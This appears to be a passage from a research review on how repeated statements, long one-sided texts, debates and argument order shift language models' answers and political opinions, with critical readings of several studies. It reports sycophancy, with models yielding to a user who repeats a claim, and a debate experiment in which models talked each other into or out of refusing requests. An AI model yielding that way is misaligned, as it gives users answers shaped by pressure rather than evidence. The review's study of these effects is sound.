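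Accuracy fell less when the prompt asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of the "exact" one. After ten copies of the statement, GPT-4o answered 81.0% of the questions correctly with the new wording, compared with 68.7% with the original, but most of the drop in Mistral's and Llama-2's accuracy remained. A model that receives the same sentence ten times may treat it as a sign of what the user wants to hear, and the word "true" makes that reading less natural.

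Bouleimen and colleagues describe GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as resilient in this experiment and liken this to their own result for GPT-5-nano. The comparison holds only in relative terms, because GPT-4o was more resistant than the small models but still lost 30 points on questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

### A thousand copies

The flattening suggests a limit, which Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. They gave six open models, with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters, a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of the same assertion. Some answers changed almost immediately, some changed only after many copies, and some never changed.

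Hu and colleagues measure $g(N)$, the score of the asserted answer after $N$ copies of the assertion minus the score, in the same context, of the answer the model gives without any assertion. They prove that, under certain assumptions, $g(N)$ approaches a fixed value $g(\infty)$ that depends on the question and the model. If this value is positive, the answer changes in the long run, and if it is negative, no number of copies can change the answer. If each copy counted as new evidence, $g(N)$ would keep growing and every answer would eventually change.

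The proof assumes an unlimited context window and a particular way of encoding word positions, so it doesn't apply to every model. However, the measurements agree with the proof. The probabilities of the possible answers stopped changing as the number of copies approached 1,000.

The researchers also estimated $g(\infty)$ from the models' internal values and used its sign to predict whether an answer would change. On average, 80% to 86% of these predictions were correct. For most of the models, however, the two reported accuracy scores are consistent with each other only if nearly all the correct predictions were of one kind, presumably that the answer would change. The results therefore give little evidence that the method can identify answers that resist repetition, which were probably a minority.

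### The same document twice

Repetition also happens unintentionally. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the context before answering, and the search may return several copies of the same text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what happens when retrieved documents conflict.

Researchers gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and each named its source. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not have learned the right answer in training, so any preference had to come from the context. The researchers presented the tables and the answers in every order. All the models preferred a table with a source to one without, and most favored tables from governments and newspapers over those from private individuals and social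 media users.

The researchers then tested three setups in which tables from social media outnumbered tables from the government. The table below gives the average change in preference, in percentage points of answer probability, compared with a baseline of one table from each source.

| Social media's side of the conflict | Change |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| Same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
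| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

The models responded mainly to repeated text, even though a second copy of one user's table adds no evidence and a second user's agreement adds at least some. When the same user's table was shown twice, all 13 models switched to the social media version. They stayed with the government's version when two users were named above a single table. A comparison of the first two rows shows that a second source added only about four points to the effect of the repeated text.

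Schuster and colleagues also told the models to consider the credibility of the sources and not to let mere repetition influence the choice. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preference for the government. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, worked better. It reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between a government and social media. They point out that removing the duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting, but that real collections contain near-copies that are harder to detect.

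The conflicts concerned factual questions with two equally plausible answers, and the researchers excluded questions of preference. The models also had to choose A or B immediately, without first writing out any reasoning that might have shown that two of the tables were identical.

### A user who repeats a view

A user who makes the same claim five times shows that they care about it and may be annoyed by disagreement, whereas a duplicated document does not. A model that gives in to the user could therefore be showing sycophancy. Real users also rarely repeat themselves word for word. They rephrase the claim, add reasons and object to the model's replies, all of which may matter more than the repetition.

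Hu and colleagues took questions from four existing test sets on sycophancy, persuasion and honesty, and compared how often each model was misled after one repeat of an assertion and after five. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, five repeats misled the model between 0% and 24% more often than one. The large increases all came from the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Falcon3-3B. On one test set, Falcon3-3B was never misled after one repeat but sometimes was after five.

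A ratio near 1 may mean that the models did not respond to the further repeats, or that the first assertion had already misled them almost every time. If one assertion misleads a model 90% of the time, the ratio can't be higher than 1.11. The ratios therefore support the claim that the first assertion usually produces most of the effect in these models, but they are weaker evidence that the models can resist a persistent user.

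### Repeated wrongdoing

Human studies suggest that findings about truth ratings should not be extrapolated to moral judgments. *The moral repetition effect*, by Daniel Effron (2022), describes how people judge bad deeds as less unethical when they encounter them repeatedly. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* extends this finding to daily life. The researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about fictitious corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, the participants rated the repeated cases as less unethical than new ones, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. They also found the repeated headlines more believable.

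The same repetition therefore made people believe more strongly that the deed had happened but condemn it less. A researcher who measured only the truth ratings, and assumed that people who believe more also condemn more, would have wrongly concluded that repetition increased condemnation.

No test of this effect in language models appears to have been published, and its direction is hard to guess. The researchers conclude that emotion plays a key role in people's leniency, and a model may have nothing like outrage that wears off. A model whose ratings rise on every scale, as Qwen's do, might seem to become harsher if 7 means "very unethical" and more lenient if 7 means "perfectly acceptable".

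The closest experiment on moral choices, *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), varied the number of stories instead of the number of copies. It gave models stories about the past behavior of a person who now faces a moral choice. The stories were neutral at first, and the researchers then replaced one, two or three of them with stories of good or bad deeds. In five of the eight models, each additional good deed made the moral choice more likely. Each additional bad deed made it less likely only in Llama-3.2-3B. But three good deeds give more evidence about a person than one does, so a model has a reason to respond to each of them. In four models, the effect of good deeds was also smaller when someone else had done them.

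*Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that prolonged exposure to negative stories made most of the tested models less accurate in moral decisions, though the size of the decline varied considerably between models. Such stories share a theme but are different texts, so the result can't be attributed to repetition.

In a second, political experiment by Griffin and colleagues, 2,153 simulated participants read a news article that predicted a fall in purchasing power. Versions that blamed politicians raised agreement with the article by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, and versions that blamed immigrants lowered it by 0.93. An earlier study of 7,286 people had found shifts in the same directions, but of only 0.08 and 0.12. The experiment shows that political framing can change a model's ratings, but each simulated participant read one article once, and the ratings of agreement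 concerned the state of the economy, not a policy.

The experiments on repeated text include very little about positions of any kind. Only ten of the 100 statements that Bouleimen and colleagues used had no clear true or false answer. One of these, "Slavery is evil", is plainly moral, and rating how true it is comes close to rating agreement with it. But most models would presumably rate it near 7 the first time they saw it, so the rating could rise almost no further with repetition. The rating of a claim such as "Stricter gun laws reduce deaths" would have more room to rise, but these experiments did not test whether repeating a claim changes a model's support for the policy itself.

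## Long one-sided reading and opposing arguments

A political book repeats a point of view many times in different words. It also supplies facts, arguments and a tone of voice, and any of these could make a model answer differently afterwards. In the main experiment on this question, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, gave them long texts to read or opponents to debate, and then asked again.

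### Fourteen texts and 51 questions

The reading experiment used the 51 pairs of political statements. The six models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the open models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Seven of the 14 texts lean conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a policy programme. The other seven lean progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. The researchers cut off each text at 80,000 words.

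In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng, the study's first author, describes Grok 4 as having been "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. This is misleading, because the researchers only put the texts in the model's context.

The prompt also included an instruction to summarize the parts that captured the spirit of the document, so by the second round of questions the context held the model's own summary as well as the book. Like the earlier answers in Armstrong's experiments, the summary may account for part of the shift.

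In a second task, the models researched the same books on the web. A research agent looked up each book by name, collected sources and summarized them. The table shows how many answers changed after each task. "Tool choice" refers to separate tasks in which the model had to act instead of stating an opinion.

| Model | Stated opinion, reading | Stated opinion, web research | Tool choice, reading | Tool choice, web research |
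|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

Grok 4's figure means that it gave a different answer to about 14 of the 51 questions, on average, after reading a text. GPT-5's figure of 13.5% is less certain because the paper's separate results for each text average 10.4%.

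The revised paper still reports no re-ask baseline, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between calls. According to AIhub's article, p-values below 0.05 rule this out. But the paper's tests for individual models only check whether the proportion of shifted answers is above zero. If that proportion counts every changed answer, ordinary variation alone would put it above zero.

The web research gives a rough substitute for the missing baseline. GPT-5 changed none of its answers in five of its 14 research runs, so it seems to answer these questions consistently without persuasion. Most of its changes after reading are therefore probably due to the reading and not ordinary variation. The other three commercial models changed about 10% of their answers after research, through ordinary variation and any effect of the research itself. After reading, this rate was 16 percentage points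 higher for Grok 4 but less than 4 points higher for Gemini, so the evidence that reading affected Gemini is much weaker.

Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect because the agents stored short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts, partly for copyright reasons. Web pages about a book may also have less effect because they tend to describe its argument and may include criticism, whereas the book argues for one side throughout. The experiment does not separate the effects of the amount of text and its one-sidedness.

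### Conservative and progressive texts

Conservative texts changed more answers than progressive ones. The next table averages the paper's results for the seven texts on each side and adds the share of conservative answers each model gave before reading anything.

| Model | Conservative answers at the start | Changed after conservative texts | Changed after progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.6% | 15.1% | 5.6% |
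| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4% | 27.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | 41.3% | 34.2% | 20.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is better evidence of a real influence than either column alone, because random changes would appear equally after both kinds of text. A new preference for one of the option letters would also appear equally after both. In either column alone, that preference could look political, because the researchers labelled the supporting statement A and the opposing one B, and the supporting statement is the progressive one in most pairs.

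Geng and colleagues point out that the models started with mostly progressive answers, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. The raw figures therefore don't show that conservative books are more persuasive. Calculating the changes as a share of the answers that could move in each direction supports their point. If every change went in the direction of the text, conservative texts converted 19% of GPT-5's progressive answers, and progressive texts converted 26% of its conservative ones. For Gemini the figures are 23% and 32%. Conservative texts still converted a larger share for Claude (40% and 29%) and Grok (58% and 49%), but the difference is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

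The effect varied greatly between texts. *Mandate for Leadership 2025* changed 31.4% of GPT-5's answers and 51.0% of Grok's. Burke's book changed only one of GPT-5's answers (2.0%), while Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which the researchers counted as conservative, changed 15.7% of Grok's. This is what we would expect if relevance matters, since a modern policy programme takes positions on many of the survey's topics and Machiavelli on hardly any. The results for progressive texts fit this explanation less well. Emmanuel Saez's *Progressive Wealth Taxation* bears directly on only a few of the 51 questions, but Grok changed 11 answers after reading it. The published averages do not show which answers changed.

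The results on the 0-to-100 agreement scale are more lopsided. Grok's ratings moved by an average of 37 points after conservative texts and −0.2 points after progressive texts. Progressive texts may still have had an effect, because the paper's scoring rule counts a move away from the model's starting side as positive and a move further into that side as negative. If a progressive book pulls a conservative answer toward the centre and makes a progressive answer stronger, the two moves can cancel out. An average of raw ratings, with progressive always at the same end, would show whether this happened.

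### How much reading it takes

To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues gave the four commercial models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of the same text. They used two conservative texts, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and two progressive ones, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen. Longer excerpts from the conservative texts generally changed more answers, and the number was still rising at 80,000 tokens. Any shift from the progressive texts usually appeared early, and further reading rarely produced a shift if there hadn't been one already.

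A longer excerpt usually covers more subjects and contains more arguments. An 80,000-token excerpt of a policy programme may include chapters on immigration and energy that a 5,000-token excerpt leaves out. The rising curve is therefore as consistent with learning from new content as with an effect of exposure alone. The researchers also picked texts that had already produced visible changes, so the curves don't show the effect of a typical book.

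Length alone is not enough to change every model's opinions. GPT-5 changed one answer in 51 after *A Theory of Justice*, which is far longer than the 80,000-word limit. The study did not test a long text with no political content, such as a manual or a cookbook. D'Avenia and Basile found that a single paragraph about a table could change a small model's Political Compass score, so a neutral book might also have an effect.

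### Opinions and actions

In the tool tasks, the model had to take an action that implied a political position. In one, it worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an application from a French business traveller whose documents were missing. When the model denied entry, a second model, GPT-5-mini, classified the decision as support for stricter immigration controls.

This classification is debatable, because an official who supports open borders might still turn away a traveller without papers if the rules require it. A change in the model's action could also come from a different interpretation of its duties.

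Stated opinions and tool choices often shifted by different amounts. After reading, Gemini's tool choices changed about twice as often as its stated opinions. After web research, GPT-5 changed almost none of its stated opinions but 9.9% of its tool choices. Geng and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that a model's actions may change without a change in its stated opinions, or the reverse.

Gemini's results suggest a simpler explanation, random variation. The share of its tool choices that changed was between 23% and 33% after each of the 14 texts, whether the text was by Scruton or by Marx, and it was much the same after web research. Random variation would produce a share that hardly depends on what the model has read. Without a re-ask baseline for the tool tasks, Gemini's 25.6% is weak evidence that reading had any influence.

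In Grok, at least, the texts influenced tool choices as well as answers. The tool choices changed in 59% to 70% of cases after the four most effective conservative texts, and in 10% to 23% after the progressive ones. The separate results average 32.5%, well above the 23.3% in the main table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### What the masking test supports

If a model becomes more conservative after reading a conservative book, it may have responded to what the book says about the topic of the question or to the book's general outlook. Geng and colleagues tried to tell these apart by finding the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. They measured closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

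They then ran two versions of the reading task, using three conservative and three progressive texts, ten survey topics, and two models. In the first version, they replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a placeholder. In the second, they gave the model only those sentences.

Grok 4's shift was 90.0% with the full conservative texts and 70.0% with the full progressive ones. The table shows the shifts when the researchers removed the closest sentences or presented them alone.

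| Closest sentences | Conservative, removed | Conservative, alone | Progressive, removed | Progressive, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 53.4% | 73.3% |

The researchers conclude that the shift comes mainly from the broader framing of the whole text, rather than from topic-relevant information, because removing the sentences with that information made no consistent difference, and those sentences alone did not produce the same degree of change.

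The first reason holds for Grok. In seven of the eight comparisons, removing the sentences lowered the shift by less than 7 points or raised it. The second reason does not hold, because fifty sentences alone produced exactly the same shift as the full text on both sides, and even ten produced most of it.

Either the closest sentences alone or the rest of the book without them was enough to cause the shift. This is unsurprising for a text that argues one side throughout. At around 25 words per sentence, an 80,000-word book has about 3,200 sentences, so removing 200 leaves 94% of it. The author's politics are still obvious from the remainder, which may also discuss the topic in words that the similarity measure missed. Geng and colleagues note that the measure captures similarity of meaning better than deeper relevance.

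The results for the sentences alone are also evidence against a simple effect of length. Fifty sentences, perhaps 1,250 words, shifted Grok's stated opinions as much as a text of up to 80,000 words.

All these comparisons rest on few answers. Three texts and ten questions give 30 answers on each side, so one answer changes the percentage by 3.3 points. The difference between 90.0% for the full conservative texts and 76.7% for ten sentences is four answers, and the only large drop, from 70.0% to 53.4%, is five. The 30 answers are also not independent, since the same questions are repeated with each text.

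The high starting figures also make it hard to tell whether one version of a text was more effective than another, because 90% of answers were already changing. Across all 51 questions, no text changed more than 51% of Grok's answers, so its answers to the ten questions in this test must have been unusually easy to change.

It is also unclear what the percentages count. The figures are 90% for conservative texts and 70% for progressive texts. If both sides used the same ten questions with the same starting answers, and the figures counted only conversions to the text's side, they could total at most 100%, because an answer that starts out progressive can only be converted to the conservative side, and vice versa. Either each side had its own questions, the starting answers varied, or the figures include changes away from the text's politics.

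DeepSeek-V3.1 adds little evidence because the full texts changed only five of its 30 answers on the conservative side and three on the progressive side. Most of the altered texts produced results within a few answers of these. The largest departure was 27.8%. No whole number of answers out of 30 gives that percentage, which suggests that some answers are missing.

### When another model argues back

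Geng and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion by having pairs of models from different developers debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. Each safety query was a request that one model in the pair would answer and the other would refuse. After up to ten rounds, the researchers asked the original question again.

After a debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 24.4%. In another version, one model tried to persuade the other with a prescribed technique. Facts and research worked best on GPT-5, which changed 72.7% of its answers, while appeals to empathy worked best on Claude, which changed 29.3%.

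GPT-5's 54.7% in debate is four times its figure for reading, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more persuasive debate is. The debate questions were moral and practical rather than political. The researchers also chose them because the models disagreed on them, which probably favours close decisions, and those are easier to reverse. A debating partner also answers the model's objections and keeps pressing, so the model may give in to end the disagreement.

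The safety queries make the models harder to compare. Claude often refused these requests, and according to the researchers this tended to convince its partner that the request might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore be decisions to refuse a doubtful request after a warning, and the combined figure does not separate these from changes of opinion on the dilemmas.

In a test with 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed most of their stated opinions in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. The early change suggests that one or two good arguments are enough to produce most of the shift in stated opinions.

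### A few arguments at a time

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured the effect of short arguments directly. It used 107 contested issues from ProCon, a debate site run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, with about 500 human-written arguments on each side. Some issues are political, such as gun control, and others are not, such as whether golf is a sport. The researchers rewrote the site's questions in neutral language, with six different wordings.

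A model answered each question with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, or with equal numbers for both sides. The arguments appeared in random order. Each condition had 15 trials per wording, so the starting position on every issue is based on 90 answers. These repeated trials showed how much a model's answers varied without any arguments, which avoids the main weakness of comparing a single answer before and after the arguments.

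The researchers tested five models on all the issues: Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To save money, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues, chosen because the first five models disagreed about them.

Short arguments could reverse an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split when asked whether historic statues should come down. It supported removal in 100% of answers when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it in 97.2% when given only arguments against. With three arguments in favour and one against, it supported removal in 93.3% of answers. With three against and one in favour, it opposed removal in 59.4%.

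A single dissenting argument sometimes outweighed all the rest. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act in every answer when it saw only arguments against the law. Including one argument in favour cut the share of negative answers to 6.7%. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument changed the share of answers on one side by more than 50 percentage points. In such cases, the model's answers did not simply follow the side with more text.

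In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model started out saturated, with at least 95% of its answers taking the same side when it was given no arguments. Every model tested on the full set also had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its position.

Some shifts went against the arguments the model had read. After reading only arguments against a ban on TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more likely to support one. Claude Opus 4 showed such reversals on 26 issues, by an average of 3 points, but the researchers attribute these to its refusals. Without arguments in its context, it declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of answers and on reparations for slavery in 74.4%. When the context contained any arguments, even balanced ones, it almost always chose a side.

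Triedman and Shmatikov combine all the conditions into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. On the full set, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 7.1, and Llama 3.1 405B lowest, at 5.2. On the ten most disputed issues, scores ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3.

These scores can be low even when arguments sway a model, because they count only conditions in which the model's most common answer flips, and they give a flip after balanced arguments three times the weight of one after one-sided arguments. A model that went from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" after one-sided arguments, and flipped in no other condition, would score 11. The paper also defines the score inconsistently. The formula compares the shares of the most common answers, so a change from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" would count as no change, but the worked example compares the shares of "pro" answers. The percentages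 for individual issues are easier to interpret.

Other studies also find that arguments in the prompt move models, but their explanations differ. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that a model's position on political claims moved toward the arguments it saw, and that arguments against its initial position could flip it. The study attributes these shifts partly to sycophancy. Neutral questions like those of Triedman and Shmatikov don't state the user's view, but a model might still take a collection of one-sided arguments as a hint about what the user thinks.

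*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) groups opinions by how they change instead of averaging them. An argument counts as convincing if it turns a neutral or negative opinion positive, and opinions that stay positive, negative or neutral form three separate groups. This distinguishes a model that already agreed from one that was not persuaded, which an average shift would not do.

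### First word or last word

A model that reads the case for stricter gun laws and then the case against will lean against the laws if the later text has more influence, and in favour if the earlier one does. Psychologists call the first pattern recency and the second primacy. Triedman and Shmatikov randomized the order of their arguments, which keeps an order effect from favouring either side overall but doesn't reveal whether there is one. They cite a 2024 study by Su and colleagues in which larger models, given conflicting factual claims, favoured the later evidence.

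In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) found the opposite in Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two project management methods. One document was an official guideline and the other a more recent team update. The model then had to choose between the two words.

The model might also like the word "Waterfall" or trust recent updates, so Fitch crossed these features, much as Huang did with yes/no questions. Over four versions of each prompt, each word appeared in each position and in each kind of document. Let $e$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses "Waterfall". The effect of position is half the difference between the average when "Waterfall" comes last and the average when it comes first:

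$$\text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{e}_{\text{last}} - \bar{e}_{\text{first}}\right).$$

The model's other preferences cancel, and a negative result means primacy.

Fitch tested ten variations of the wording on 13 pairs of words. The result was negative in all ten, indicating primacy, and ranged from −0.17 to −0.88. A model with no other preference would choose the first document's answer 54% of the time at −0.17 and 71% of the time at −0.88. Primacy was strongest when the documents had neutral headings and were identical except for the answer. It was weakest when the headings identified the kind of source and the two documents used different sentences.

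Presenting the documents as an official guideline and a fresh update, in both the headings and the text, had about four times the effect of their position. Since real political texts differ in wording, source and quality, position may matter less for them than for Fitch's near-identical documents. But the test used one small model and questions about office vocabulary, so this is only a guess.

Legal disputes are closer to political argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had several models act as judges and reversed the order of the two parties. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The rate would be 0% for a judge that ignored order and 100% for one that always favoured the first party.

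The researchers also asked the models to decide the same disputes several times without reading any arguments. In almost all cases, the verdicts varied much less than they did when the order of the arguments was reversed. This check is useful but imperfect, because a model may be more consistent when it has less to read. Repeating the trials with the arguments in the same order would give a closer comparison.

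According to the study, the same judge model might favor the party presented first in one case and the party presented last in another. Order could therefore decide many of a model's verdicts even if the model showed no average preference for either position.

In a debate, position has an additional effect because the first speaker also influences what the others say. *When Order Matters* (2026) had one strong model and two weaker ones take turns discussing benchmark questions. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had considerably more influence on the majority's final answer, and the group was right more often. The advantage may come from the weaker models repeating or building on the first answer, so the result is weak evidence about how one model weighs two texts in its context.

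The most direct political evidence comes from *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Three agents, playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant, debated in all six possible speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on attitudes in the debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents took more right-leaning positions in the opening statements and early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning positions when the Democrat did.

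The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Each side had spoken several times by then, so the first speaker's opening text was a small part of the context. A model that reads one long text for each side and then answers has no later rounds in which the difference could fade. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a model two opposing political books in both orders, so it is unknown whether the first or the second book would have more influence.

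## Why order and repetition can change an answer

To judge whether a shift is an error, we need a standard for how far the text should have moved the answer. Bayes' rule gives one for claims that are either true or false.

### A reader who follows Bayes' rule

The reader starts with some odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

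Suppose a reader puts the odds that stricter gun laws reduce deaths at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The reader then sees a report that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. The odds become 1 to 2, or 33%. If a second report is three times as likely to appear when the claim is false, the odds fall to 1 to 6. They would also be 1 to 6 if the second report had come first, because multiplying the odds by 2 and dividing them by 3 gives the same result in either order.

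An exact copy of the first report has a factor of 1, since anyone can copy a report whether or not the claim is true. After three copies the odds are still 1 to 2. A reader who took the copies for three independent reports would multiply by 2 three times, reach 2 to 1, or 67%, and judge the claim probably true on the evidence of one report.

Order matters when it carries information, such as when a later message corrects an earlier one. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine how much a change in the odds should affect support for a law, because that also depends on values. But if two contexts contain the same information, a reader whose opinion depends only on that information will give the same answer after either one.

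Most real repetition falls between exact copies and independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) covers this range with a numerical task. Two sources each issue three reports on a hidden yes/no fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, so a single report changes the odds by a factor of about 1.86. The researchers varied the dependence between one source's reports from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies), told the models all of these numbers and asked for a probability. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and roughly how many Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

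| Dependence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

Haiku treated three copies of a report almost like three separate reports, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. But Opus and Sol could reason before answering and Haiku had its reasoning turned off, so the difference may not come from the models themselves. Opus and Sol were also told exactly how much the reports depended on each other. When the researchers described this dependence only in words and withheld some of the other numbers, the two models matched the full calculation in 32% and 44% of cases. Political texts rarely come with even a verbal description of how much they depend on each other.

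Discounting all repetition is also a mistake. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but made its answers worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and they also became less accurate whenever the reports were not exact copies.

### Tests of order invariance

Observations are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, as with flips of the same coin. A Bayesian reader who knows this makes the same prediction whatever order the flips come in. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence called the martingale property. If a model fills in some unseen flips with its own guesses, its prediction for a later flip should stay the same on average, because the guesses contain no new information:

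$$P(\text{next flip} \mid \text{data}) = P(\text{any later flip} \mid \text{data}).$$

Researchers gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence many times. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models drifted outside that range. Most models failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records.

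A model that fails this test can't be treating the data as exchangeable, although one that passes might still be sensitive to order. The drift also matters for questionnaires that keep earlier answers in the conversation. A model's own answers contain no new information about gun laws, but they can still change its next answer, as Armstrong found when changing a single recorded "yes" to "no".

Chlon and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian reader. Averaged over many orders, its predictions may be close to the Bayesian ones, and predictions from a single order may be only slightly worse. After 256 examples of a yes/no outcome, the prediction loss of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per example above the ideal, and that of the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits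 above.

These losses are small for prediction, but the errors behind them matter more for opinion research. Answering 58% where the correct figure was 50% would add only about 0.02 bits of loss, yet 8 points is as large as the shifts in the Clinton–Gore poll. The measured loss includes every kind of error, so order may account for only part of it. A user also sees the answer for one order, not the average across orders.

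Training can make a model less sensitive to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, shuffling the earlier trials 50 times hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with known statistics. It shows that models can depart from the Bayesian benchmark but does not identify why, and more than one cause may affect the same answer.

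### Copying and averaging

Most language models use components called attention heads. For each new token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on a weighted average of the information stored there. An induction head uses these weights to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "gun laws reduce deaths" appears once and "gun laws reduce" appears again later, the head finds the earlier "reduce" and makes "deaths" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, presents strong causal evidence for the role of these heads in small models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. Hu and colleagues cite later work that traces runaway repetition in generated text to particular heads or neurons.

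If copying causes a shift in opinion, the shift should depend on the exact words in the prompt. Repeating "Many people support this law" should make the answer "support" more likely, and so should repeating "Nobody should support this law". The effect should weaken if the researcher rewords each repetition or replaces the answer words with arbitrary codes.

The averaging in attention can also explain why later copies add less and less. Suppose a head gives one copy of a sentence a fifth of its total weight, and every further copy gets the same attention score as the first. Two copies together get 33% of the weight, five get 56%, ten get 71% and a thousand get 99.6%. As copies are added, the head's output moves toward the sentence's contribution and eventually almost stops changing.

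Real models stack many such heads, but Hu and colleagues' proof that repetition has a limit relies on the same averaging. They also tested this layer by layer. At 1,000 copies, 87% to 100% of the layers had settled by their loosest criterion and 34% to 95% by their strictest, depending on the model and test set.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested questions closer to opinions, using contested claims and questions for which people or web pages support opposing answers. Four copies of a record moved the choice toward its side by 9 to 52 percentage points across six open models. The researchers then presented the same 160 words supporting one side, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 points in the four models they tested.

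Copying could explain some of this, because four records also repeat the headings and labels around the text. In a stricter version, both prompts had six slots with identical headings and the same number of tokens, and the text filled either one slot or four. The effect was smaller, at 0.6 to 13.3 points, but still positive in all 16 comparisons. Extra repeated words can't account for the remaining effect. The models seem to respond to the number of apparent documents as well as to their wording.

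### Position in a long context

A model may also use some parts of its context more than others. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) studies the same problem in yes/no judgments about evidence, and averages over different orders to estimate whether the evidence is sufficient.

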